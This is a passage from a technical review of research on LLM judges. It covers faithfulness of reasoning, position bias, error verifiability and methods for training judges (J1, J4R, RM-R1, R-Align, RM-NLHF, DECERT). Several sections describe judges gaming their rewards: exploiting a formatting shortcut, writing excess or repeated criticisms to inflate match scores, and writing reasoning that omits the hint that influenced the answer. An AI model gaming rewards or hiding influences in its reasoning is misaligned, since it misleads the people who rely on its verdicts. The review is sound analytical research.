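where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts, a standard measure of how alike they are in meaning. A δ of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more alike than that, so the published values probably don't come from the published formula.

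A second measure was the share of explanations that were closer in meaning to the label the experimenters had favoured than to the opposite label. An even split would give 0.5. The highest score was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B, and three of the five judges scored 0.10 or less. Without a comparison with explanations written when there were no labels, these figures don't show that the explanations followed the labels.

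The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that irrelevant information changes verdicts than that judges reshape their explanations to match. It covers only summaries and small models, and the results have no confidence intervals.

### Giving the verdict before or after the explanation

As with Jin and Chen's code reviewers, an explanation written after the verdict can't have produced it, although asking for one can affect the verdict. An explanation written first can influence the verdict, but it may only justify a choice the model was already going to make.

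van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of order on personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the explanation came first, compared with a prompt that asked for the verdict first. It also shows the effect of moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing instructions.

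| Model | Same prompt repeated | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Writing the explanation first changed more verdicts than repetition did, so the order probably has some effect. But moving the instructions changed about as many verdicts without adding any reasoning, so much of the change could come from a general sensitivity to how the prompt is arranged. The comparison with repetition also overstates the effect, because the repetition figures come from the full set of dilemmas, while the order tests used equal numbers from each verdict category. The equal numbers gave extra weight to cases of shared blame or no blame, where verdicts were least stable.

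When the models explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, they were slightly less likely to blame one side alone (67.2% of verdicts, compared with 71.0%). The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so we can't tell whether this made the models more accurate. A judge comparing two solutions to a mathematics problem may also depend more on its written working than a model weighing up a quarrel does. The Qwen3 judges improved greatly on mathematics when they used thinking, which is stronger evidence that reasoning can improve a verdict.

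Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for checks in 9,831 pieces of reasoning by models trained to reason at length. A model's verdicts agreed across the three prompts 37.9% of the time on dilemmas where checks appeared under all three, compared with 76.2% where checks appeared under none. The difficulty of the dilemmas probably explains the gap, since the models tended to check their reasoning on the same ones.

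### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated this test with three small models and found that the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches.

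They argue that this result shows the reasoning is incomplete, which is not the same as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters. The reasoning may leave out the hint and still contain steps the model used to reach its answer.

One of their tests replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. Among cases classed as unfaithful by the hint test, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and up to 60% in one. For two larger models, the highest figure was 72%. In most settings, though, more than half of the answers stayed the same without the reasoning. The reasoning may still have played a part in those cases, since the hint was still in the question and could have led the model to the same answer directly.

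A second test separates the two routes by which a hint can act. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

As an invented example, suppose the probability starts at 10%. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises the probability to 25%, an indirect effect of 15 points. If the reasoning played no part in producing the verdict, inserting it would not change the probability.

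With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. The written reasoning therefore helped cause the answer and carried some of the hint's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether it would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Even so, a person reading a single attempt might usually see no mention, because a 13% chance per attempt is enough to produce at least one mention in 16 attempts 89% of the time. The model used to detect mentions was also unreliable, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The main results on the effect of the reasoning held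 up when they kept only texts with no words from the hint.

These experiments used question-answering models, but the same argument applies to judges. A judge biased towards the first answer might search the second one harder for faults. The faults it lists could all be real, and listing them could lower the second answer's score. The rationale would then support the verdict and help cause it, even though the order of the answers determined where the judge looked. Swapping the answers might reveal this, but reading the rationale would not. An experimenter could also insert the rationale from one order into the other and measure how much of the bias is due to the rationale.

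### Whether justifications help readers catch wrong answers

People often read a rationale to decide whether to trust a result, so it has to help them tell correct results from incorrect ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They studied models explaining their own answers, but a person reading a judge's rationale faces the same problem.

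Their measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater could tell this from the answer alone. It then averages the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Because each group has equal weight, a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, as with balanced accuracy.

In one study, 19 undergraduates assessed answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. This difference, about four judgments out of 152, is too small to show that the justifications did harm. But they gave these students no clear help, probably because the students could work on the problems themselves.

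Three language models answering without any reasoning of their own improved from 55.0% to 84.8% accuracy when they saw the justification. The starting figure is low partly because Zhu and colleagues chose problems that a model would judge correctly only about half the time without reasoning first. When the models could reason briefly, they reached 85.0% from the answer alone and 90.8% with the justification. A justification is most useful to readers who could not otherwise check the answer, but they are also the least able to notice when the justification is wrong.

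Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to write justifications with the lowest verifiability, and the loss was concentrated on wrong answers. Preference training seems to contribute. Some of the wrong answers that Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave to school mathematics problems fooled raters who saw the answer alone. When raters also saw the justification, they recognised 71.7% of these answers as wrong after supervised fine-tuning but only 60.2% after DPO, a form of preference training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes all of a model's explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removes clues that would have alerted readers to mistakes.

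*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had the most trouble spotting a missing step in a chain of reasoning. Similarly, an unchecked requirement can be hard to notice when a judge's rationale discusses all the others well.

Zhu and colleagues made errors easier to detect by adding new information to justifications. Rewriting justifications in a different style did not help, and neither did wording that reflected the model's confidence more accurately. For mathematics, the researchers compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to highlight inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. A judge could similarly include the output of a calculation or the passage that contradicts a claim, so that a reader can check the verdict without trusting the judge's account.

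## Training a judge on its verdicts alone

A calculation or a fact-check makes a judge's justification more useful, but developers commonly reward only the verdict when they train a judge. They collect pairs of answers with a known winner, let the judge write its reasoning and a verdict, and reward it for picking that winner. This outcome-only training is easy to set up because each pair needs only a label, and nobody has to decide in advance what good reasoning looks like.

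Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can still encourage it to check its work. In an invented example, a judge writes many judgments of the same pair and checks the arithmetic in 20% of them. It is right 80% of the time when it checks and 55% when it doesn't, or 60% overall. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, judgments with a check average 0.2 above the group's mean reward and those without average 0.05 below it. GRPO therefore makes checks more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on them directly.

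But GRPO can only reinforce text that the judge already writes. If one in a thousand of its judgments contains a check, a group of five has a 0.5% chance of containing one. Lucky guesses earn the reward too, so training also reinforces a lot of empty reasoning.

The training pairs may also contain shortcuts. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found one in a public set of about 80,000 pairs. In roughly 30% of the set, mostly mathematics and code, the worse answers contained a formatting marker that the better answers lacked. The researchers removed these pairs. A judge trained on them could have earned full reward by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote about the mathematics.

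### How J1 builds pairs and handles their order

Outcome-only training requires knowing which answer is better, even for requests that have no single right answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on EvalPlanner's 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 from real chatbot conversations and 5,000 from competition mathematics. In the conversation pairs, the answer labelled worse was written for a slightly different request. The label is correct only if that answer is a worse reply to the original request, which should usually be true.

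These pairs probably favour habits such as solving the mathematics problem to find which result is wrong, or rereading the request to find which answer does not meet it.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried several ways to reduce position bias. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and in one version the judge earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge. The pairs had no true scores, so this judge earned a reward whenever it gave the better answer the higher score.

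The table shows results for judges built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second figure in each cell is the share of pairs where the verdict changed when the order was reversed or, for the pointwise judge, where the two scores tied.

| Judge | JudgeBench: right in both orders / changed or tied | PPE correctness: right in both orders / changed or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 32.3% / 37.4% | 30.2% / 44.1% |
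| Trained on one random order per pair | 36.6% / 32.9% | 38.3% / 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 42.0% / 27.7% | 39.1% / 36.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 45.4% / 26.0% | 43.9% / 28.7% |
| Pointwise, trained | 57.7% / 8.0% | 53.8% / 9.4% |

Most of the pointwise judge's large lead over the best pairwise judge comes from the scoring rule. A pairwise judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped is still right in one of the two orders, and random guessing would break ties correctly half the time. If changed verdicts and ties both earn half credit, the lead falls from 12.3 to about 3 points on JudgeBench and from 9.9 to 0.2 points on PPE correctness. The pointwise judge is much more consistent, but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

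### J1's results and reported habits

The larger J1 judge started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The JudgeBench column gives position-consistent accuracy.

| Judge | PPE correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner-70B | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
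| J1-70B | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

J1 improved on the untrained model in every column. EvalPlanner is a useful comparison because it used the same training pairs and differed only in method. J1's reinforcement learning beat EvalPlanner's DPO by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, or 12 of 350 pairs, but scored half a point lower on RewardBench. At 8 billion parameters, J1 led by much more on JudgeBench, 42.0 to 30.2.

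Whitehouse and colleagues say their judges reach better verdicts because they write criteria, compare answers with their own reference answers, and re-check correctness. They also describe the judges comparing the two responses with each other. Their evidence is a set of examples, which doesn't show how common these habits are or whether the verdicts depend on them.

The pairwise judge's prompt already included instructions to give criteria, compare the responses in detail and, when helpful, write a reference answer. Re-checking is the only one of the four habits that the prompt didn't include.

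A second version of J1 was prompted to write a plan and then carry it out. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the first version's simpler prompt tended to produce richer reasoning, with more criteria, reference answers and re-checks. The 8-billion-parameter judges were about equally accurate with either prompt, scoring 85.7 on RewardBench and 42.0 on JudgeBench with the simpler one, and 85.8 and 44.3 with the planning one. If the simpler prompt did produce more of these behaviours, the extra ones had little effect on accuracy.

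### Teaching a judge that both orders are the same case

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as separate cases, even when both are in the training data. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed how training compares the judgments. Their judge writes 32 judgments of each pair, 16 in each order. A right verdict earns 1 point, and the format adds or subtracts half a point. Training then calculates an advantage A for each judgment, which sets how strongly to reinforce it or, if A is negative, discourage it:

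A = (R − mean of all 32) / (spread of all 32) + (R − mean of the 16 in this order) / (spread of those 16)

R is the judgment's reward, and the spread is the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would use only the second term. Suppose the judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other, always with the correct format:

| Judgment | Each order separately | All 32 pooled | J4R's sum |
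|---|---|---|---|
| Right, easier order | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Wrong, easier order | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Right, harder order | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| Wrong, harder order | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The pooled term matters most for a judge that always picks the first answer. Such a judge is right all 16 times in one order and wrong all 16 times in the other. Within each order, every judgment's reward equals the average, so ordinary GRPO gives no training signal. Pooling the two orders rewards the right verdicts and penalises the wrong ones.

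The separate term is also necessary. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues used only the pooled term, the judge barely improved. They attribute this to pooling giving too little credit to the few correct verdicts in the harder order.

J4R is CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, trained further on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logical reading questions. The table shows results on JudgeBench. The last column is calculated from the other two, since a judge that changes its choice when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders.

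| Training | Right in both orders | Same answer chosen in both orders | Average accuracy over the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's judgments | 42.9% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| DPO on a larger model's judgments | 46.6% | 68.3% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate cases, twice the training | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% |
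| Pooled term only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 64.4% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% |

Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for harder reasoning, because judges trained that way still change their verdicts so often when the order of the answers is swapped that they seem to be guessing. On ReasoningJudgeBench, their set of 1,483 pairs, the largest RM-R1 judge they tested chose the same answer in both orders 66% of the time, compared with 81% for J4R and the 50% expected from random guessing.

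J4R is itself a form of reinforcement learning, and the last column suggests it mostly made the judge more consistent between the two orders. On JudgeBench, its average accuracy over both orders rose by only 1.6 points, and the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. The pattern is the same on ReasoningJudgeBench, where average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. J1's training seems to have improved accuracy more directly, since its 70-billion-parameter judge gained 7.2 points on PPE correctness in a single order.

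One of J4R's published judgments shows how hard it is to tell whether a judge has checked anything. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. One answer finds only base 21. The other also finds base 49 and gives the correct total, 70. The judge picks the second answer and correctly says that the first was wrong to treat 21 as the only base. But it shows no calculation, although a short one would confirm base 49, where 17 and 97 equal 56 and 448 in decimal, and 448 is 8 × 56. The judge may have done this silently, or it may have only noticed that one answer listed a base the other lacked.

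### Starting from copied reasoning or from none

J1 and J4R learn useful reasoning from their own judgments, while RM-R1 first learns from reasoning written by stronger models. RM-R1's prompt has the judge classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes criteria, weights them and justifies the choice. For reasoning, it solves the problem before evaluating the answers.

To get examples of reasoning to copy, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge almost 9,000 pairs of answers. About a quarter of its judgments were wrong, so they gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty judgment along with the correct verdict and had it write a corrected version. A substantial part of the copied reasoning therefore came from a model that had already been given the correct verdict, and some of it may justify a verdict well without being a good way to reach one.

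After fine-tuning the judge on these examples, Chen and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They also trained judges without the copied reasoning and with simpler prompts. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for judges built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
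| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| GRPO with a plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| GRPO, prompt asks for criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| GRPO, prompt also sorts requests by type | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Copied reasoning, then GRPO (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The table only weakly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusions that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that copied reasoning helps "across all axes". GRPO with a plain prompt produced 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain, the prompt instructions added 1.3, and copied reasoning added 0.6. Copied reasoning lowered accuracy on mathematics and code. Most of its benefit was on ordinary chat, where it added 3 points, or about 11 pairs, but accuracy remained slightly below the untrained model's.

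Training a judge to copy reasoning may help more on benchmarks other than RewardBench. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on the same 9,000 pairs, one to copy the reasoning and the other to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 89.0 and the verdict-only judge 88.8. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday requests, they scored 72.0 and 66.9. Adding GRPO raised the reasoning judge's RMB score to 73.0. The table compares training methods only on RewardBench, so it can't show whether GRPO without copied reasoning would have done as well on RMB.

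Training was also less stable when the judge had not first copied examples. Without this step, a 14-billion-parameter judge wrote longer and longer reasoning, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. With it, the reward rose smoothly, and the judge's reasoning became more concise before growing longer.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference in reasoning with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without copied reasoning preferred a bare list of symptoms because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 used better criteria, giving accuracy the highest weight (40%), and correctly preferred the other answer. It criticised the list for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it called untypical of the disease. At least the second objection is doubtful, because vision loss is a recognised complication that can occur when sickle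 cells block blood vessels in the retina.

### Supervised training on sorted judgments

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained RISE-Judge without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o analyse pairs of answers step by step, locating and explaining each error. They kept a judgment only if GPT-4o picked the right answer whichever answer came first, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 20,000 examples. The fine-tuned judge then wrote six judgments of each harder pair, on which GPT-4o had failed or been inconsistent, and DPO trained it to prefer the judgments with the right verdict.

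In one of the GPT-4o examples, a user wants the word "ravioli" in bold, and one answer puts "salad" in bold too. GPT-4o correctly identifies this error, but first it writes a line of praise for each of clarity, informativeness, logic, relevance and coherence, and it uses the same sentence about clarity for both answers. A model fine-tuned on this text learns to reproduce the empty checklist as well as to identify the error, because supervised training does not favour one over the other.

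On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87.0 without further training and 87.7 after training only to imitate GPT-4o. Applying DPO directly to the Instruct model, using judgments sorted by verdict, gave 91.8, and combining both stages gave 92.7. DPO therefore seems to have helped much more than imitation. However, the DPO pairs apparently came from the judge that had already learned from GPT-4o, so the DPO-only result may still include some of GPT-4o's influence.

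Yu and colleagues think copying teaches a judge the form of a step-by-step judgment and DPO makes the judgment accurate. They illustrate this with one mathematics problem. Both fine-tuned judges wrote a detailed analysis of it, but only the one trained with DPO found the error and gave the right verdict.

In J4R's comparison, both fine-tuning and DPO lowered accuracy on JudgeBench. This differs from RISE-Judge's result, probably because J4R's comparison used judgments written by Llama-3.1-70B, while RISE-Judge's DPO stage used the judge's own. TRACT's judge also did worse when it learned only from GPT-4's reasoning. The benchmarks and starting models differ too, so this explanation isn't certain.

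### Where the habits come from

A habit in a trained judge's text could come from the prompt, the starting model, a teacher's examples or the judge's own training. For these four judges, the evidence looks like this:

| Judge | Habits in its judgments | In the prompt? | In a teacher's examples? | Evidence on the habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Criteria, reference answers, comparison, re-checking | All except re-checking | No | Examples |
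| J4R | Naming mistakes | Yes | Not in this training, but it began as a trained judge | Examples |
| RM-R1 | Weighted criteria, solving first | Yes | Yes | A case study, and tests that removed instructions |
| RISE-Judge | Step-by-step analysis, locating errors | Yes | Yes | A case study |

The RM-R1 tests come closest to removing a behaviour. Removing the instructions about criteria and request types lowered the score by 1.3 points, but a judge can still write criteria or solve a problem without those instructions. DeepSeek's reward model gives more direct evidence, since its score fell by 2.4 points without its principles.

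Xu and colleagues also compared two prompts on JudgeBench. CompassJudger's usual prompt has the judge solve the problem first, while theirs omits this step. With their prompt, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.1% for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but fell from 54.3% to 50.3% at 14 billion and from 59.1% to 54.6% at 32 billion. These gaps amount to 12 to 16 pairs, and the prompts differ in other ways, including whether they allow ties. Still, the pattern fits the results of *No Free Labels*, where a judge's own solution helped only when the judge could solve the problem.

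The starting model matters. Xu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour correct reasoning it could already produce. When they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same way as J4R, its JudgeBench score rose from 38.9% to 52.3%. It gained more than CompassJudger-7B did from the same training but still finished 4.6 points behind. This fits their view, but it would also fit if the training taught both models something new and CompassJudger-7B started with a higher score.

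Training a model to copy a strong model's general reasoning doesn't reliably make it a good judge either. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat the ordinary Llama model by 11.3 points on RM-Bench but scored 2.6 points lower on JudgeBench. Solving problems step by step evidently helps with some judgments but doesn't make verdicts consistent when the order of the answers changes.

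J1's re-checking is the habit most likely to have been learned in judge training, because neither the prompt nor a teacher supplied it. But Llama may have re-checked answers before that training, and examples from the trained judge alone can't show whether it did.

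## Training a judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts

To find out what verdict-only training does to a judge's reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with GRPO on the same pairs, changing only the reward. They rewarded one copy for the right verdict alone. To earn its reward, the other also had to give reasons that matched those of human annotators.

### Changing only the reward

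The training pairs came from HelpSteer3. As in their Rationale Consistency measure, a second model matched the judge's ranked reasons to separate points from the annotators' explanations. The reward is a product:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is average precision, a measure that search-engine researchers use to score ranked results:

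R_rationale = (1/h) Σₖ P(k) · m(k)

Here h is the number of human points, m(k) is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose people made four points and the judge gives five reasons:

| Reasons that match a human point | Calculation | R_rationale |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
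| Third, fourth and fifth | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 | 0.36 |
| None | 0 / 4 | 0 |

The judge receives these rewards only if its verdict is right. Putting the same three reasons first doubles the reward. A judge rewarded only for its verdict would receive 1 in every row.

Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, a right verdict with no matching reason gets zero reward, just like a wrong verdict. If no judgment in a group contains a matching reason, GRPO gets no training signal from that pair. A verdict-only reward gives no signal when every verdict in the group is right, but the product can still give a higher reward to the judgments with better reasons.

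| Judge | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

With the reward for reasons, the smaller model judged 32 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs correctly, and the larger model 22 more. More than half of each model's gains were on knowledge questions. The larger model judged 40 of the 42 coding pairs correctly, up from 32. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to check code properly, but verdicts alone can't establish that, and the smaller model got only two more coding pairs right.

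### How the reasons changed

The two rewards had opposite effects on the judge's reasons:

| | Before training | Rewarded for verdict | Rewarded for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale Consistency on creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

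During training, the two judges reached the right verdict about equally often. The verdict-only judge could therefore stop locating errors without losing reward. It increasingly gave reasons such as "Response B is more detailed", or "the code has a logical error" without saying where the error was.

The near disappearance of one-sided praise is less impressive because the human lists contain only problems, so the reward pushes the judge towards criticism. The lists can't explain why praise more than tripled under verdict-only training, since that reward didn't use them. But they may explain part of the fall in Rationale Consistency, because a judge that describes what is good about the better answer will match fewer of the listed faults.

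On creative writing, where different annotators had written the reasons, the reward for reasons raised consistency by only 0.014, compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. Much of what the judge learned may be specific to the subjects and annotators in its training data. The reward still prevented the large drop that verdict-only training caused.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. The judge then began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons, because the reward no longer depended on whether the verdict was right.

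### Reference reasons written by a model

Few preference datasets include human explanations. For *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons. When a pair had only a label, they told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged several annotators' reviews into one, treating their findings as true.

During training, a grader picks out the decisive reasons in the reference and checks whether the judge's explanation names them. The judge scores 1 if its verdict is right and the grader accepts its explanation, and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and offers a bulleted list of advice, while the other talks about the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points would score 0, because the reference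 prefers it for its empathy.

A reference explanation written to fit a known label may be a rationalisation. Lai and colleagues told Gemini that if the answers had no important differences, it should explain how minor ones, such as tone or formatting, justified the label. If the label is wrong or arbitrary, the judge learns to give a reason that nobody had for choosing it.

The table shows results for judges built on Qwen3-14B. Each cell gives the share of verdicts that were correct, followed by the share of those correct verdicts whose explanation missed the decisive reasons.

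| Training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% / 40.0% | 87.9% / 20.1% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| Verdict only | 75.5% / 46.9% | 88.1% / 29.0% | 65.7% / 45.7% |
| R-Align | 76.3% / 29.2% | 92.0% / 14.6% | 65.7% / 26.9% |

Training on verdicts alone made the verdicts slightly better and the reasons clearly worse on all three test sets, much as Wang, Liu and colleagues found. But the reasons don't always get worse. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons changed by about 2 points or less on each set, and it fell on HelpSteer3.

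R-Align greatly improved the reasons but did much less for the verdicts. Compared with verdict-only training, it raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3 and 3.9 on RewardBench 2, and made no difference on PPE. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the differences were 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1 points. Human preference labels partly reflect taste, so better reasoning may have less room to improve accuracy on them than on JudgeBench.

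### Predicting how well a critique would match

Wang, Wang and colleagues kept human critiques as the reference and trained another model to extend them to pairs that had none. Their judge, RM-NLHF, earns −1 for an unusable format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. A right verdict earns a bonus of up to 1 if the main points of the judge's critique match the human critique well enough. A right verdict with poor reasons still earns a reward, which it does not in the other two methods.

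The measure of matching was easy to exploit. When the reward depended on the share of human points that the judge covered, the judge learned to write too many criticisms. Wang, Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also penalises points that match nothing. After long training, the judge began repeating the same criticism, so they told the grader to look for repetition. The average precision used by Wang, Liu and colleagues has a similar weakness, because adding reasons to the end of a list never lowers the score. Their tests limited every judge to a fixed number of reasons, so longer lists can't explain the rise in Rationale Consistency.

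Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, Wang, Wang and colleagues used a copy of the judge's starting model that outputs a number in place of text. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The judge writes critiques and verdicts for both kinds of pair.
2. GPT-5 mini compares the critiques with the human ones where these exist, which gives the rewards for those pairs.
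3. The predictor learns to predict these rewards from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique.
4. The updated predictor estimates the bonus for pairs without human critiques.
5. The judge trains on the rewards from both kinds of pair.

The predictor has to keep learning because the judge's critiques change during training. A frozen predictor started out about as accurate as one that kept learning, but it gradually got worse.

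Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the predictor by hiding the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and varying the reward on that half. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two small reasoning models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

| Reward on the half without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and frozen predictor | 54.9% | 62.7% |
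| Verdict and updated predictor | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated predictor only | 55.8% | 61.4% |

When the verdict was dropped from the reward, the Qwen judge did no worse, but the Llama judge's scores fell by 2.2 points on average, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. Together with the failure that Wang, Liu and colleagues saw, this suggests that rewarding reasons alone is risky, even if it doesn't always fail.

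In the full training run, removing the reward for reasons lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The published averages are 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it. But the seven published scores with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The reward also changed the judge's vocabulary. On HelpSteer3's validation set, its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained only on verdicts. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while the verdict-only judge more often wrote "comprehensive" and "clear". This fits the growth of empty praise in the other experiment.

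### Scoring a rationale without a reference

A valid rationale can differ from the reference, and a rationale can resemble the reference while making false claims. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) do without reference reasons. Their method, DECERT, scores a rationale from 0 to 1 on how well it supports its own verdict in three respects:

- Soundness measures whether the rationale's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
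- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the rationale deals with. GPT-4o mini lists up to six issues from the question and the two answers, without seeing the rationale, and weights each from 1 to 3.
- Decision support measures whether the rationale's comparisons are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion it leaves open favoured the other answer.

One of their examples asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, reports 0.0859 hours and concludes that the trip takes about five minutes. Consider this invented rationale:

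"B converts the speed of light wrongly, so A wins on correctness. A answers in hours and B only in minutes, so A wins on following instructions. A is better."

For science questions, DECERT weights correctness at 0.40, instruction-following at 0.25, completeness at 0.20 and clarity at 0.15. The claim about the conversion is true and scores 1. The claim about minutes is half true, because B also gave a figure in hours, so suppose it scores 0.5. Suppose also that the list of issues contains the conversion error, with a weight of 3, and the wrong unit, with a weight of 1.

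| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1^0.40 × 0.5^0.25 | 0.84 |
| Coverage | (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / (3 + 1) | 0.88 |
| Decision support | (1 + 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.15) / 2 | 0.65 |
| Overall | Cube root of the product of the three | 0.78 |

The rationale omits completeness and clarity, so their weights count against the verdict. (The calculation assumes that the half-true claim is good enough to count towards the decision.) If the judge had added that the answers tie on both, decision support would have been 0.83. The formula therefore gives a judge some incentive to mention every criterion, even when doing so adds nothing useful.

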